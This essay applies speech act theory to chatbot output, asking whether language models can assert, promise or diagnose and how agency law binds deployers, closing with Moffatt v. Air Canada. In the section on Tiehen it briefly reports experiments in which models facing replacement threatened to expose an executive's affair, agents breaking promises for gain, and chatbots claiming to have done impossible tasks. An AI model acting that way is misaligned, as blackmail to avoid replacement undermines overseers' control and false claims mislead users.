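# When AI text counts as an act, and who can authorize it

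## How words perform acts and what authority they need

People use words to do more than describe the world. Someone who says "I promise" takes on a duty, and a registrar who pronounces two people married changes what they owe each other. Philosophers call these speech acts, and developed the theory of them in the 1950s and 1960s with human speakers in mind. The theory has a new use now that computer programs write sentences that would be promises, diagnoses or legal advice if they came from a person with the right standing.

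The sentence "You have shingles" means nearly the same thing whoever says it, but what the speaker does by saying it varies. A doctor who says it to a patient after examining his blisters has made a diagnosis, which goes into a medical record and can lead to treatment. An actor who says it to another actor in a hospital drama has told nobody anything. A friend who says it after having had shingles herself has given an opinion, perhaps a warning, but no pharmacist or insurer will act on it. If a chatbot writes it in reply to a photograph, it is harder to say what the chatbot has done, and it helps to know first what the three people had or lacked.

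### Saying, doing and causing

In *How to Do Things with Words*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin (1962) used the term "performatives" for utterances that look like statements but perform acts. They do not fit philosophers' long-held assumption that the purpose of a statement is to describe a fact, truly or falsely. A person who says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" while smashing the bottle against the stem is naming the ship, and it makes no sense to ask whether the sentence is true. The same goes for "I give and bequeath my watch to my brother" in a will, or "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow." Austin had heard that American courts let a witness repeat someone else's performative words where the hearsay rule would normally exclude such a report, because the witness is reporting an action.

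On Austin's account, a person who promises in bad faith has still promised. He rejected the view that the real promise happens in the speaker's mind and that the words only record it. If that were so, anyone with a private reservation could claim never to have promised, and the bigamist would have an excuse for his "I do."

Austin then stopped sorting sentences into sayings and doings, because stating something is also an action and can go wrong in similar ways. A remark about the present King of France, when France has no king, has something in common with a bequest of a watch the speaker does not own. Austin instead separated three layers within any utterance.

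- The *locutionary* act is saying certain words with a certain sense and reference. The doctor says, of this patient, that he has this disease.
- The *illocutionary* act is what the speaker does in saying them. The doctor diagnoses.
- The *perlocutionary* act is what the speaker brings about by saying them. The doctor alarms the patient, or persuades him to stay away from his pregnant sister.

The middle layer carries what Austin called illocutionary force, which meaning alone does not determine. A hearer may understand "It is going to charge" and still not know whether the speaker meant it as a warning or a remark about the bull. A rough test for distinguishing force from effect is whether someone can perform an act by saying that she is performing it. A speaker can warn someone by saying "I warn you that," but cannot convince someone by saying "I convince you that." The Stanford Encyclopedia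 of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* refines this test by defining a speech act as a kind of act that someone can perform by meaning that she is performing it. The refinement matters because saying the right words is not enough. A man who mutters "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in his sleep has not made a promise.

Austin also held that a judge who hears what was said should be able to tell which illocutionary act the speaker performed, but not what effects followed. A warning that nobody heeds is still a warning. But the act does require one effect, which Austin called uptake. The hearer must grasp both what the words mean and what the speaker is doing with them. A speaker has not warned an audience that did not hear her or that took her words for a joke.

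### How an act fails

Austin called a performative that goes wrong "unhappy" rather than false. He listed six conditions for a happy one, now usually called felicity conditions. There must be an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, and the people and circumstances must be right for it. The participants must carry out the procedure both correctly and completely. If the procedure calls for certain thoughts or intentions, the participants must have them and behave accordingly afterwards.

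If any of the first four conditions fails, the result is a misfire, meaning that the speaker has said the words but the act has not happened. A husband who says "I divorce you" in a country that recognizes no such procedure is still married. A couple is not married if the purser conducts the ceremony when only the captain may. If someone offers a bet and nobody accepts it, no bet has been made. If only the last two conditions fail, the result is an abuse, meaning that the act happens but is defective, as when someone promises with no intention of keeping the promise.

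A doctor who says "You have shingles" without examining the patient, just to clear the waiting room, abuses the procedure, but the diagnosis stands in the record until someone corrects it. If the speaker turns out to be an impostor, however, the hospital and the pharmacy do not count the statement as a diagnosis at all.

A misfire can still have consequences. Austin's bigamist has not married a second time, because the law does not let him, but he has committed bigamy. So the fact that an act was void is no evidence that the speaker did nothing wrong.

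The speaker's authority falls under Austin's second condition, that the persons be appropriate. He imagined walking up to a ship on the stocks, breaking the bottle and proclaiming "I name this ship the *Mr. Stalin*," without having been chosen to name it. Everyone agrees that the ship does not get that name. One can say that the speaker lacked the capacity, that no accepted procedure exists for strangers to name ships, or that the speaker skipped the part of the procedure that involves getting appointed. Austin did not think the choice between these explanations mattered in theory. In his example of orders, someone on a desert island who is told "Go and pick up wood" may reply "I don't take orders from you," whereas the captain of a ship has genuine authority to command. On one reading, part of the procedure is that the people who are to obey have already accepted someone as the person who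 gives orders.

Austin's six conditions don't cover the actor's case. An actor diagnoses no one by speaking her lines, even if she holds a medical license. Austin set aside words spoken on stage, in a poem or in soliloquy as "parasitic" on ordinary speech. He also set aside duress and accident, which can undermine any kind of action.

### What kind of act a diagnosis is

Austin sorted illocutionary acts into five classes, which he admitted were rough. He put "diagnose" among the verdictives, along with "acquit," "estimate" and "rank." A verdictive delivers a finding based on evidence, and Austin said the finding may be "official or unofficial." He put "advise" among the exercitives, which he described as the exercise of "powers, rights, or influence," along with "appoint," "order," "pardon" and "warn." He listed "promise" first among the commissives, which commit the speaker to a course of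 action. Behabitives cover social responses such as apologies, and expositives show how the speaker's words fit into an argument or conversation.

Austin's "exercitive" heading could mislead because it covers both appointing, which requires holding an office, and advising, which requires only influence, and often not much of it. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the American philosopher John Searle made the related complaint that Austin had grouped urging someone to do something with simply bringing it about. A person who appoints a chairman makes him chairman rather than recommending that he become chairman.

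Searle rebuilt the classification around the point of each act and what he called its direction of fit. He borrowed an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down everything he buys, so both end up with the same list. If the detective writes "bacon" when the man bought pork chops, he can fix the mistake by correcting his list. If the shopper buys pork chops when his list says "bacon", changing the list doesn't fix the mistake, because his purchases were meant to match it. Searle's five classes, with examples from a clinic, are as follows.

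| Class | What the speaker does | Direction of fit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives (later "assertives") | Commits herself to something's being true | Words to world | "The rash follows a single nerve." |
| Directives | Tries to get the hearer to do something | World to words | "Start these tablets today." |
| Commissives | Commits herself to a future action | World to words | "I will call you on Friday." |
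| Expressives | Expresses an attitude to a fact taken for granted | None | "I'm sorry you are in such pain." |
| Declarations | Makes something so by declaring it so | Both | "You are discharged." |

Searle classifies "advise" as a directive and "appoint" as a declaration. "You have shingles" looks like a representative, since it is true or false. But Searle also identified a mixed kind of act that is both representative and declaration. When an umpire calls a runner out, he makes a claim about what happened at the base, and he may be mistaken. If the call survives appeal, the runner is out for the purposes of the game, whatever the facts were. Searle argued that institutions need such acts because an argument over facts has to end before the next step can follow.

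"Diagnose" can mean reaching a finding, which anyone may do, or conferring a status, which only some people can do. Suppose a doctor and a friend each tell a man he has shingles. The doctor has better grounds, but she has no more power than the friend to make the claim true, and her error cannot give him the disease. Her diagnosis does, however, make him a patient with a diagnosis for the insurer, the employer and the pharmacist, which the friend's cannot do. Searle pointed out that a person can even diagnose silently, without performing any speech act, but that must mean reaching the finding, since a silent diagnosis cannot confer the status. Much of the disagreement about whether someone "really" diagnosed comes from switching between the two meanings.

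### Acts that rest on an institution and acts that need only understanding

In *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, P. F. Strawson (1964) argued that only some illocutionary acts are conventional, whereas Austin had held that all are. A jury foreman's "guilty" is a verdict because court procedures make it one, and marriage likewise depends on established procedures. A cricket umpire can dismiss a batsman by saying "out", but a spectator cannot. However, someone who tells a skater "The ice over there is very thin" may well be warning him, and the only conventions involved are those that give the words their meaning.

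On Strawson's view, the speaker's intentions make the utterance a warning. In an analysis Strawson took from the philosopher H. P. Grice, the speaker intends the skater to be on his guard, intends him to recognize that intention, and intends this recognition to be part of his reason for taking care. Strawson showed that these three intentions are not enough. Suppose a man plants evidence for some claim, knowing that a second man is watching, but the watcher does not realize that he knows. The watcher sees that the planter wants him to believe the claim, trusts the planter's motives, and believes it for that reason. All three intentions are present, yet the planter has not *told* him anything. To require that communication be open, Strawson added a fourth condition, that the speaker must also intend the hearer to recognize the second intention.

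He did not claim that the list was now complete, and some philosophers reject the approach. Millikan (2021), in *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, credits Strawson with two of the most characteristic themes of the modern theory but objects to the whole Gricean account of communication. The division between the two kinds of act does not depend on that account, because the two kinds fail in different ways. A skater can understand a warning and ignore it without breaking any rule. Once everyone in court has understood the foreman's verdict, it can fail to take effect only if somebody has breached the procedure.

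Institutional acts can also succeed without the speaker's intention or the hearer's understanding, both of which warnings need. A bridge player who lets slip the word "redouble" may have redoubled without meaning to, if the players apply the rules strictly. A will can pass on a watch even if nobody ever reads it. Strawson owed this objection to Austin's doctrine of uptake to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Intention and understanding matter less when an act takes effect through the form of words and the speaker's office.

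Strawson warned against treating the two kinds as a complete sorting, and many everyday acts lie between them. An order usually depends on a social position, but Searle observed that an armed robber without one can order people to raise their hands because he has a gun. According to Searle, promising to visit a friend requires no institution outside language, while christening, excommunicating and declaring war all do. Strawson also described a speaker whose job is to give out information or advice on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and who may be merely the "mouthpiece" of another agency with intentions of its own. Help desk workers are a familiar example.

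The friend at the kitchen table can therefore give a warning as fully as any doctor can, because she only has to be understood and doesn't need anyone's permission.

### Three roles of authority

The word "authority" covers three different things in cases like these, and a distinction between kinds of rule helps separate two of them. Searle's *Constitutive Rules* (2018) contrasts the rule that Americans drive on the right with the rules of chess. The driving rule regulates an activity that already exists, but there is no chess without its rules, or most of them. Rules like those of chess, which are constitutive, typically have the form "x counts as y in context c," and they build on one another. Uttering a certain sentence counts as making a promise, making certain promises counts as taking on a legal obligation, and taking on certain obligations counts as getting married. Authority may be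 missing at a higher step even when every step below it is in order.

Legal systems contain both regulative and constitutive rules. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2018), in *The Occasions of Law (and the Occasions of Interpretation)*, defines law for his purposes as the state-connected institution that creates and enforces both. So knowing only that a law requires authority for an act doesn't tell us what happens when that authority is absent.

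**Without authority, the act may not exist.** A man with no medical training writes the name and dose of an antiviral drug on a pad, signs it, and hands it to a neighbor with a rash. He has recommended the drug but not prescribed it, because under the law only a licensed prescriber's order counts as a prescription. The pharmacist has no prescription to fill, even if the drug and dose are exactly what a doctor would have chosen. If the man forged a doctor's name, he has probably also committed a crime, like Austin's bigamist, who is guilty even though his second marriage never took effect.

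**An act can be forbidden and still be performed.** Suppose a retired accountant tells a tenant, for a fee, that she may withhold her rent until the landlord repairs the boiler, and the local law reserves such advice to lawyers (licensing statutes differ a good deal on this). The tenant has still received legal advice. She understood it as advice, she can follow it, and it may be correct. If unlicensed advice were not advice, a ban on it would forbid nothing. The ban is a regulative rule, like the rule of the road, because people told each other what the law allowed long before anyone licensed lawyers. A constitutive rule can also apply, since the accountant's advice may well lack some of what usually comes with a lawyer's, such as confidentiality, but it is still advice.

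**An act performed in words may or may not bind someone other than the speaker.** A clerk in a furniture shop tells a customer, "We'll deliver by Friday or you get your money back." The customer understands her and buys the sofa. Someone has clearly made a promise, and agency law, the rules on when one person's words commit another, determines whose promise it is. If the shop told the clerk she could make such offers, she had actual authority and the shop, her principal, is bound. If the shop never told her so, but put her behind the counter in its uniform with its order forms and so led customers reasonably to believe that she could, she had apparent authority and the shop is generally still bound. If she had neither, the shop is not bound unless it later adopts the promise, and she may be liable to the customer for claiming authority she lacked.

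The rule in the clerk's case is constitutive. A promise an agent makes within her authority counts as the principal's promise, so the principal owes the duty. Searle argued in 1964 that to utter certain words under certain conditions is to promise, and that to promise is to undertake an obligation, even if a weightier consideration later overrides it. In his example, Jones promises on his own behalf to pay Smith five dollars. When an employee makes the promise, we must also determine who owes the obligation, and commercial law offers much more guidance on that question than philosophy does.

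Whether the clerk was permitted to promise a refund is also a separate question from whether her promise binds the shop. If her manager had forbidden such promises that morning, she could lose her job for making one, but the shop may still owe the refund because the customer didn't know about the instruction.

### The chatbot's sentence

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces new text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A chatbot is a product built on a language model. The deployer is the company that offers the system to the public, whether or not it built the model. Most of what a model writes is free text, which is prose for a person or another program to read. A model may also issue a tool call, which is a structured request that other software carries out, such as an instruction to refund a payment or send an order to a pharmacy.

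Researchers already apply Austin's layers to AI text. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) treats what a generative language system writes as a speech act with a locution, an illocution and effects. This separates a system's behavior, such as stereotyping a group, from the harm that follows in the world. The framework is useful for measuring harms, but it assumes that a system's output performs acts, so it cannot settle whether a model is a speaker in Austin and Strawson's sense.

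Even with that question unsettled, the three roles of authority can be separated in the chatbot's case. If the chatbot writes "You have shingles" under a photograph, a reader can take it as a finding, a warning or advice whether or not anyone holds a license. For an insurer to count it as a diagnosis, some rule must give it that status. If the law reserves diagnosis to doctors, the deployer may be in legal trouble even if no rule gives the sentence that status. And if the chatbot adds that the clinic will see the patient tomorrow at no charge, the clinic's owner is the person to ask whether the offer was authorized.

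## Whether a language model can perform a speech act

Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot that writes "You have shingles" has told the reader anything, though the reader can act on the sentence without knowing the answer. They have argued mostly about assertion, the act of stating that something is so, and much less about promises, diagnoses and advice, which raise different problems.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, people use chatbots because the answers are informative often enough, so informing people is arguably what the answers are for. Second, chatbots seem to switch between kinds of act, since users complain when a factual answer is false but not when a short story they requested is. Third, a chatbot will usually defend what it wrote if challenged, explain it, and withdraw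 it when shown to be wrong. A talking clock does none of these things. Williams and Bayne don't think this proves that chatbots assert things, and they consider the opposing arguments weighty.

### Denials based on intention

The simplest of those arguments is that speaking is a kind of acting, acting requires an intention, and language models have no intentions. In one of Williams and Bayne's examples, ants happen to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The ants have asserted nothing, partly because they were not trying to say anything. The philosopher Reto Gubelmann, whom they cite for this objection, supports the last premise with a distinction from Kant. Organisms maintain themselves and so have goals of their own, while artifacts serve goals that their makers gave them. Gubelmann concluded in 2024 that language models, being artifacts, cannot act and therefore cannot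 speak, at least for now.

According to Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gubelmann thinks a model's words can have meaning, because meaning rests on a community's norms for using words, and those norms leave traces in training data that a model can learn. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the stricter view that people use models within linguistic practices but the models do not take part in them, because they bear no responsibility for what they produce. It follows that a model cannot literally lie. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, also deny that models are autonomous agents, but describe them as automata that can take part in conversation. So philosophers who agree that models lack agency still disagree about how much that rules out.

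The premise that models have no intentions can be questioned. Williams and Bayne point to an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of internal activity in two models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true. Another team found compact internal states that represent a task, such as translating into Spanish, and could start or stop the task by intervening on them. Such states function in some ways like beliefs and intentions. They are still far from an intention to inform a particular person of something, and they do not answer Gubelmann's Kantian point, which concerns whose goals they are. But it is not obvious that a speaker needs goals of her own for each thing she says, since a shop clerk can promise Friday delivery because her employer wants to sell sofas.

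If the argument works anyway, it rules out the acts that Strawson thought depended on the speaker's intentions, such as warning and advising, and probably the kind of promise one friend makes to another. It does not rule out acts that take effect under an institution's rules, since a bridge player can redouble without meaning to. A hospital could adopt a rule that a system's output counts as a diagnosis in its records, and the output would then have that status whether or not the system intended anything. The argument has a strange consequence for legal advice. A chatbot could give a tenant a clear and correct account, tailored to her lease, of when she may withhold her rent, and nobody would have advised her. A law against unlicensed advice would miss this case unless it covered the company that offers the chatbot.

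### Tiehen's causal argument

Tiehen (2026) argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that models cannot have intentions about minds, which he thinks speech acts require. He leaves open whether they have intentions of any other kind.

1. No system can learn causal relations from statistical associations alone.
2. Language models learn only from statistical associations, so they do not understand causation.
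3. A theory of mind, meaning the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others and predict their behavior from them, is a causal theory. It has clauses such as "fear causes flight."
4. So language models have no theory of mind.
5. To perform a speech act, a speaker must intend to affect a hearer's mind by getting the hearer to recognize that intention.
6. So language models perform no speech acts.

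Tiehen takes the first two steps from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrates them with church records from Murcia, Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, the probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for rain in the previous month. More plausibly, long dry spells lead people to pray and also tend to end in rain, but the records would also fit the explanation that prayer causes rain. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) can exceed P(rain) even though P(rain | do(prayer)) does not, where "do" marks something a person brings about rather than observes. A learner must start with some causal assumptions to choose between the two explanations.

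That point about inference is sound, but the second step no longer describes the systems in use. Unlike a table of rainfall, text contains people's causal claims, including reports of what happened when somebody changed something. Pearl allows that a machine could use causal models that people supply, and a textbook supplies them in prose. Tiehen would need a further argument that a network cannot pick them up in that form. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which what the model does affects what it learns from. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents built on language models reason and call tools in a loop. A coding agent that changes one line, reruns a failing test and compares the results is making an intervention and observing its effect. This doesn't prove that the agent has the concept of a cause, much less of a belief, but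 it does mean that a limit on passive learners doesn't apply to the agent.

Models could still lack a theory of mind for some other reason, but Tiehen has to explain why they do well on tests of it. In one study he cites, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about sixth-order mental states (I know that you believe that I want, and so on), compared with 82% for people. He suggests that models learn how words like "believe" and "want" go together, without inferring any hidden mental states.

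*Assertion and Belief* (2026) offers some support for that suggestion. It tested 12 models on Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it is raining." Such a sentence could be true, but a speaker who asserts it undermines her own assertion. The models mostly recognized the oddity, and their own speech followed a norm of assertion, but they did not use that norm to reason about the speaker when they judged other people's sentences. Their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule instead. A model can evidently judge an utterance correctly without working out what the speaker must believe, although larger proprietary models may behave differently.

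Tiehen also proposes a behavioral test. He argues that theory of mind is so useful that a model with it ought to use it all the time, so regular lying or threats of blackmail in pursuit of goals would be "far more compelling evidence" than any benchmark. (*Doing Things with Words* (2025) similarly criticizes evaluations for largely overlooking how language connects to action.) He discounts the threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to the philosopher Seth Lazar in 2023, because the chatbot did not follow up on them and seemed to have no goal in making them.

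The evidence since then mostly counts against Tiehen. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from several companies had access to a fictional firm's email and faced replacement. Many threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he called off the replacement. Tang and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which agents broke promises when doing so benefited them. Tiehen could reply that researchers built these situations to tempt the models, and that he asked for regular behavior. He could add that a model may reproduce the pattern of blackmail from stories about it. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts what language-model agents say to each other in the deception game *Among Us* into Searle's five classes, but this cannot settle what mechanism produced the words, so that question remains open. By Tiehen's own standard, though,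 his argument is now a weak reason to think current models cannot perform speech acts.

The fifth step is also doubtful for some of the most important acts. Tiehen extends his conclusion from assertions to promises and declarations because all speech acts may depend on intentions toward a hearer's mind. That view is reasonable for promises and advice. But a will takes effect even if nobody reads it, and a discharge order could too, so it is hard to see why a system would need a theory of mind to issue one. Tiehen acknowledges that his argument also doesn't apply under some theories of assertion, such as the theory that to assert something is just to express a belief.

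### Function, sanctions and degrees

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for a system to make assertions, neither of which mentions intention. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because the function of its outputs is to be probable continuations. A model also tuned for correctness, or for sticking to its sources, may meet the first requirement but fails the second.

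Sanctioning, in their sense, has three parts. Hearers track the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. To show why the third part is needed, they imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users track its accuracy and it responds to their reports, but it does not seem to assert anything. The two chatbots they discuss by name, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow, are in the same position, because nothing is good or bad for them.

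The third part is the easiest to challenge. A company isn't conscious, yet people treat its press releases as assertions and punish it for false ones. If a company's stake in its reputation is enough, we need an explanation of why a model has nothing at stake when its developer will withdraw it after too many bad answers. Perhaps the difference is that a company's losses fall on people who care about them. In that case, the requirement points to whoever runs the model rather than to the model itself.

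Neither requirement transfers fully from assertion to other acts. A promise does not describe anything, so the first requirement would need a substitute, such as a function of committing somebody. The second seems to suit promises even better than assertions, since it is hard to say what a promise is if nobody can be held to it. Diagnosis fits the first requirement well, because a model tuned on medical records has a descriptive function if any model does, but unlike a doctor, the model cannot lose a license. Legal advice combines a description of the law with a recommendation, and a chatbot could meet the first requirement only for the description.

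Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. On that view, the man with the rash has no justification for taking an antiviral on the chatbot's word until somebody accepts responsibility for it. This may be too strong, because a chatbot's good record of accuracy is some evidence for what it says, whether or not anyone vouches for it. But an insurer or a court would want someone to accept responsibility for the sentence before relying on it.

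Williams and Bayne propose a category between speakers who can assert things and those who can't. A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" has not quite asserted that she went to the zoo, because she only partly understands words, other minds and the norms of speech. She is a *proto-asserter*, much as a child taking her first steps is on the way to walking. They think chatbots are proto-asserters too, with a different mix of strengths. A chatbot has some of the understanding that assertion requires, something like beliefs, and a fair understanding of the norms, and it responds to correction. A thermometer does not qualify, because it cannot explain its readings or switch to telling a story.

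Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, had already rejected partial speech acts, arguing that promising, asserting, appointing and betting do not come in degrees. The two sides may be addressing different questions. The capacities behind speech clearly come in degrees, but many of its consequences do not. For example, a shop either owes a refund or it doesn't. Contract law already handles this for children, whose abilities grow gradually while a fixed age determines whether they can back out of most contracts. "Proto-advice" is a natural enough description of what a chatbot gives a tenant, but a "proto-diagnosis" would be of no use to a pharmacist, who needs to know whether a prescription is valid.

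### The company as speaker

On the proxy view, a person or a company performs the speech act and the machine only delivers it. Williams and Bayne trace the idea to Philip Nickel, who in 2013 compared artificial speech to the words of an eight-year-old girl sent to the store for flour. Her father is the one making the request, even though she says the words. Green and Michel developed the idea in 2022. In one of their cases, a police department implicitly endorses the traffic fines its system issues.

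Williams and Bayne object that in a typical exchange with a general-purpose chatbot, nobody wrote or approved the sentence, and no person or company has agreed to stand behind everything the chatbot writes. They concede that the police department is an easier case, but say that relying on such cases narrows the view. This matters little for consequential acts, because the promises people most need to rely on tend to come from systems that a clinic, shop or airline has set up to do business with them.

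Their second objection, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, is a dilemma. A proxy who reads from a script only relays words, and chatbots seem to do more than that. A proxy who chooses her own words is herself asserting what her principal believes, so she needs all the capacities that chatbots supposedly lack. The dilemma has some force for assertion, but much less for promising. The furniture clerk who promises delivery by Friday is making the shop's promise, not reporting its beliefs. The rule that makes her words the shop's could also cover a program's words, regardless of what happens inside the program.

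A proxy cannot act with a standing that its principal lacks. A software company can make promises through its chatbot, but it has no medical license, so it cannot give the chatbot's statements the status of a diagnosis. It can still give a user medical advice through the chatbot, though doing so may breach the licensing law.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts the proxy view for purchases. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the customer an apology. Löhr doubts that the view covers a system that keeps learning from its owner after the sale. He imagines an "Alexa 2.0" whose manual tells buyers to expect mistakes for a year or so. The device promises to buy its owner a new product as soon as it comes out, but fails to do so. Amazon's technicians find no defect and cannot explain the failure. Nobody at the company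 chose the promise or could have predicted it.

Löhr describes a "speech act responsibility gap", in which a person receives a promise from a chatbot and nobody is responsible for it. The older term "responsibility gap" covers harm done by learning machines that no human could foresee or control, such as a crash involving a self-driving car. Löhr thinks the new gap differs because speech creates duties toward particular people. If a man promises to mow his neighbor's lawn and doesn't, only the neighbor can complain. He thinks we can either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots, which he prefers, or conclude that they do not speak and admit that we have no words for what they do.

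Much of Löhr's responsibility gap seems to depend on the manual. Amazon escapes blame in his story because it warned buyers and the product works as advertised, but a legislature or court could still hold a company liable in those circumstances. Agency law can hold the furniture shop to its clerk's promise even though the shop neither foresaw nor controlled it. Löhr could reply that he is interested in personal accountability rather than legal liability, and it is true that the owner cannot sensibly resent Amazon for the forgotten purchase as he would resent a friend. But this loss is smaller than "nobody is responsible" suggests, and on Löhr's own account contracts mostly fall outside the gap. His claim that we cannot describe chatbots without words like "promise" also proves little, since people say that a cash machine refused their card without thinking it owes them a reason.

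Tang and colleagues assess a machine's promises without settling who made them or what the speaker intended. They call a promise "empty" if, when it was made, nothing in the agent's tools or set-up could carry it out. "I'll remind you tomorrow" is empty if the program runs only when the user writes, and "A colleague will call you back" is empty if the program has no way to pass the request to anyone. They sent 293 requests for help of this kind to models in several set-ups. With no tools, and no information about what would happen after the conversation, four open-weight models of modest size promised something impossible or claimed to have done it already in 45.9% of their replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, though the same model also served as the judge. The test applies one of Searle's conditions on promising, that the speaker be able to do what is promised, and requires no view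 about the speaker's mind. An empty promise may still bind someone. For example, a clinic may have to answer for its chatbot's promise of a callback even if the chatbot had no way to arrange one.

### Promises in the inbox

Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, starts from emails that make a promise, give an order or offer a job. Speech act theorists usually require that the speaker have an intention, or else that there be uptake, which they usually explain as recognizing that intention. But a recipient can no longer be confident that a person wrote the email. This leaves two options. People can keep the theory and stop treating emailed promises, orders and offers as real unless they know that a human wrote them, which would severely disrupt office work. Or they can accept that language models can perform these acts and give up the requirement of intention.

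The first choice may be less drastic than Cousens suggests. If intention is required, an email that a manager wrote and meant is still a promise. The recipient is less confident that it is one, but forged letters posed that problem long before language models did. Many cases are also simple. A manager who reads a model's draft and sends it under her own name has made the promise herself, and Tang and colleagues likewise do not count text that an agent drafts for a user as the agent's own commitment. The difficult case is an agent that answers email without anyone checking its replies.

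For that case Cousens proposes that an utterance's force consists in what it adds to the "conversational score," the philosopher David Lewis's term for, roughly, a running record of what the participants have said and may now take for granted. An emailed job offer changes the record whoever or whatever wrote it, since the applicant can now accept. This is a sensible account of whether an offer has been made, but by itself it does not establish whose offer it is or whether the employer has to honor it. The account works best for advice, which the recipient can weigh, question or ignore, and worst for an official diagnosis, because a patient and a chatbot can both treat "You have shingles" as settled while the insurer, which was not part of the conversation, does not.

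### What depends on the answer

A court can decide a customer's claim for a refund without deciding whether the company's chatbot can perform a speech act. It can ask whether the company provided the chatbot and whether she reasonably relied on it, and the law already attributes many automated contracts to the businesses that use the software. If she sues over careless advice instead, the court can ask how carefully the company tested the system. Gubelmann, Tiehen, and Williams and Bayne could all accept the same judgment.

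Other claims depend on what a speaker knew or intended. Fraud, for instance, generally requires that the speaker knew a statement was false, or did not care whether it was true, and meant the hearer to rely on it. Suppose a landlord's chatbot tells a tenant that she may never withhold rent, when the law sometimes allows it. If a manager instructed the chatbot to say so, knowing it was false, the tenant can point to the manager's knowledge. If nobody at the company knew the chatbot would say it, she must either show that the model had the knowledge or bring a different claim. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT has neither knowledge nor intent. On Tiehen's view, it would be hard to show that the model intended to deceive her, because that is an intention about her beliefs. On Williams and Bayne's view, the model might have something like the relevant belief, and the court would have to decide how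 similar to a belief that state must be.

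## How a chatbot's promise binds the company that runs it

Suppose the furniture shop replaces its clerk with a chatbot, which writes to a customer, "We'll deliver by Friday or you get your money back." The sofa arrives on Monday. To decide whether the shop owes her a refund, a court would first establish what the chatbot wrote and whether a reasonable customer would take it as a commitment. It would then decide whether the words count as the shop's, and finally what she can recover.

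*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) points out that contract law judges a party's intention by what a reasonable person would have understood it to be. A seller whose software has no intentions is therefore in much the same position as one who promises in bad faith, and both owe the buyer what was promised. The wording of the promise matters more than whether the software has intentions. "You should have it by Friday" is probably an estimate, while a sentence that names a deadline and a consequence reads like a term of the sale. Most of the legal argument so far has been about who the chatbot's words should be attributed to.

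### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case that British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided on written evidence alone. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already traveled could still claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the site, where the airline's policy ruled out claims made after travel.

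Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee put the reduced fare at about $380 each way (all sums are in Canadian dollars). There was no evidence that the employee said whether Moffatt could apply for the reduced fare later. Moffatt paid $794.98 to fly out and $845.38 to fly back, and applied for the refund on November 17, well within the 90 days. The airline refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct policy.

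Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission." That theory was Rivers's reading of the airline's argument, though later accounts often attribute it to the airline directly. The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the information, since companies generally answer for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

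Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong, and did not find that Air Canada had made a contract to give the refund. He found all five elements of negligent misrepresentation: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and Moffatt lost money as a result. On negligence, he observed that Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. The airline also invoked the terms of its tariff, but that defense failed because it did not produce them.

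Rivers calculated that the two flights would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate, including taxes and charges, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. The two ticket prices in his ruling add up to $10 more than the total he used, so Moffatt seems to have received $10 too little. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

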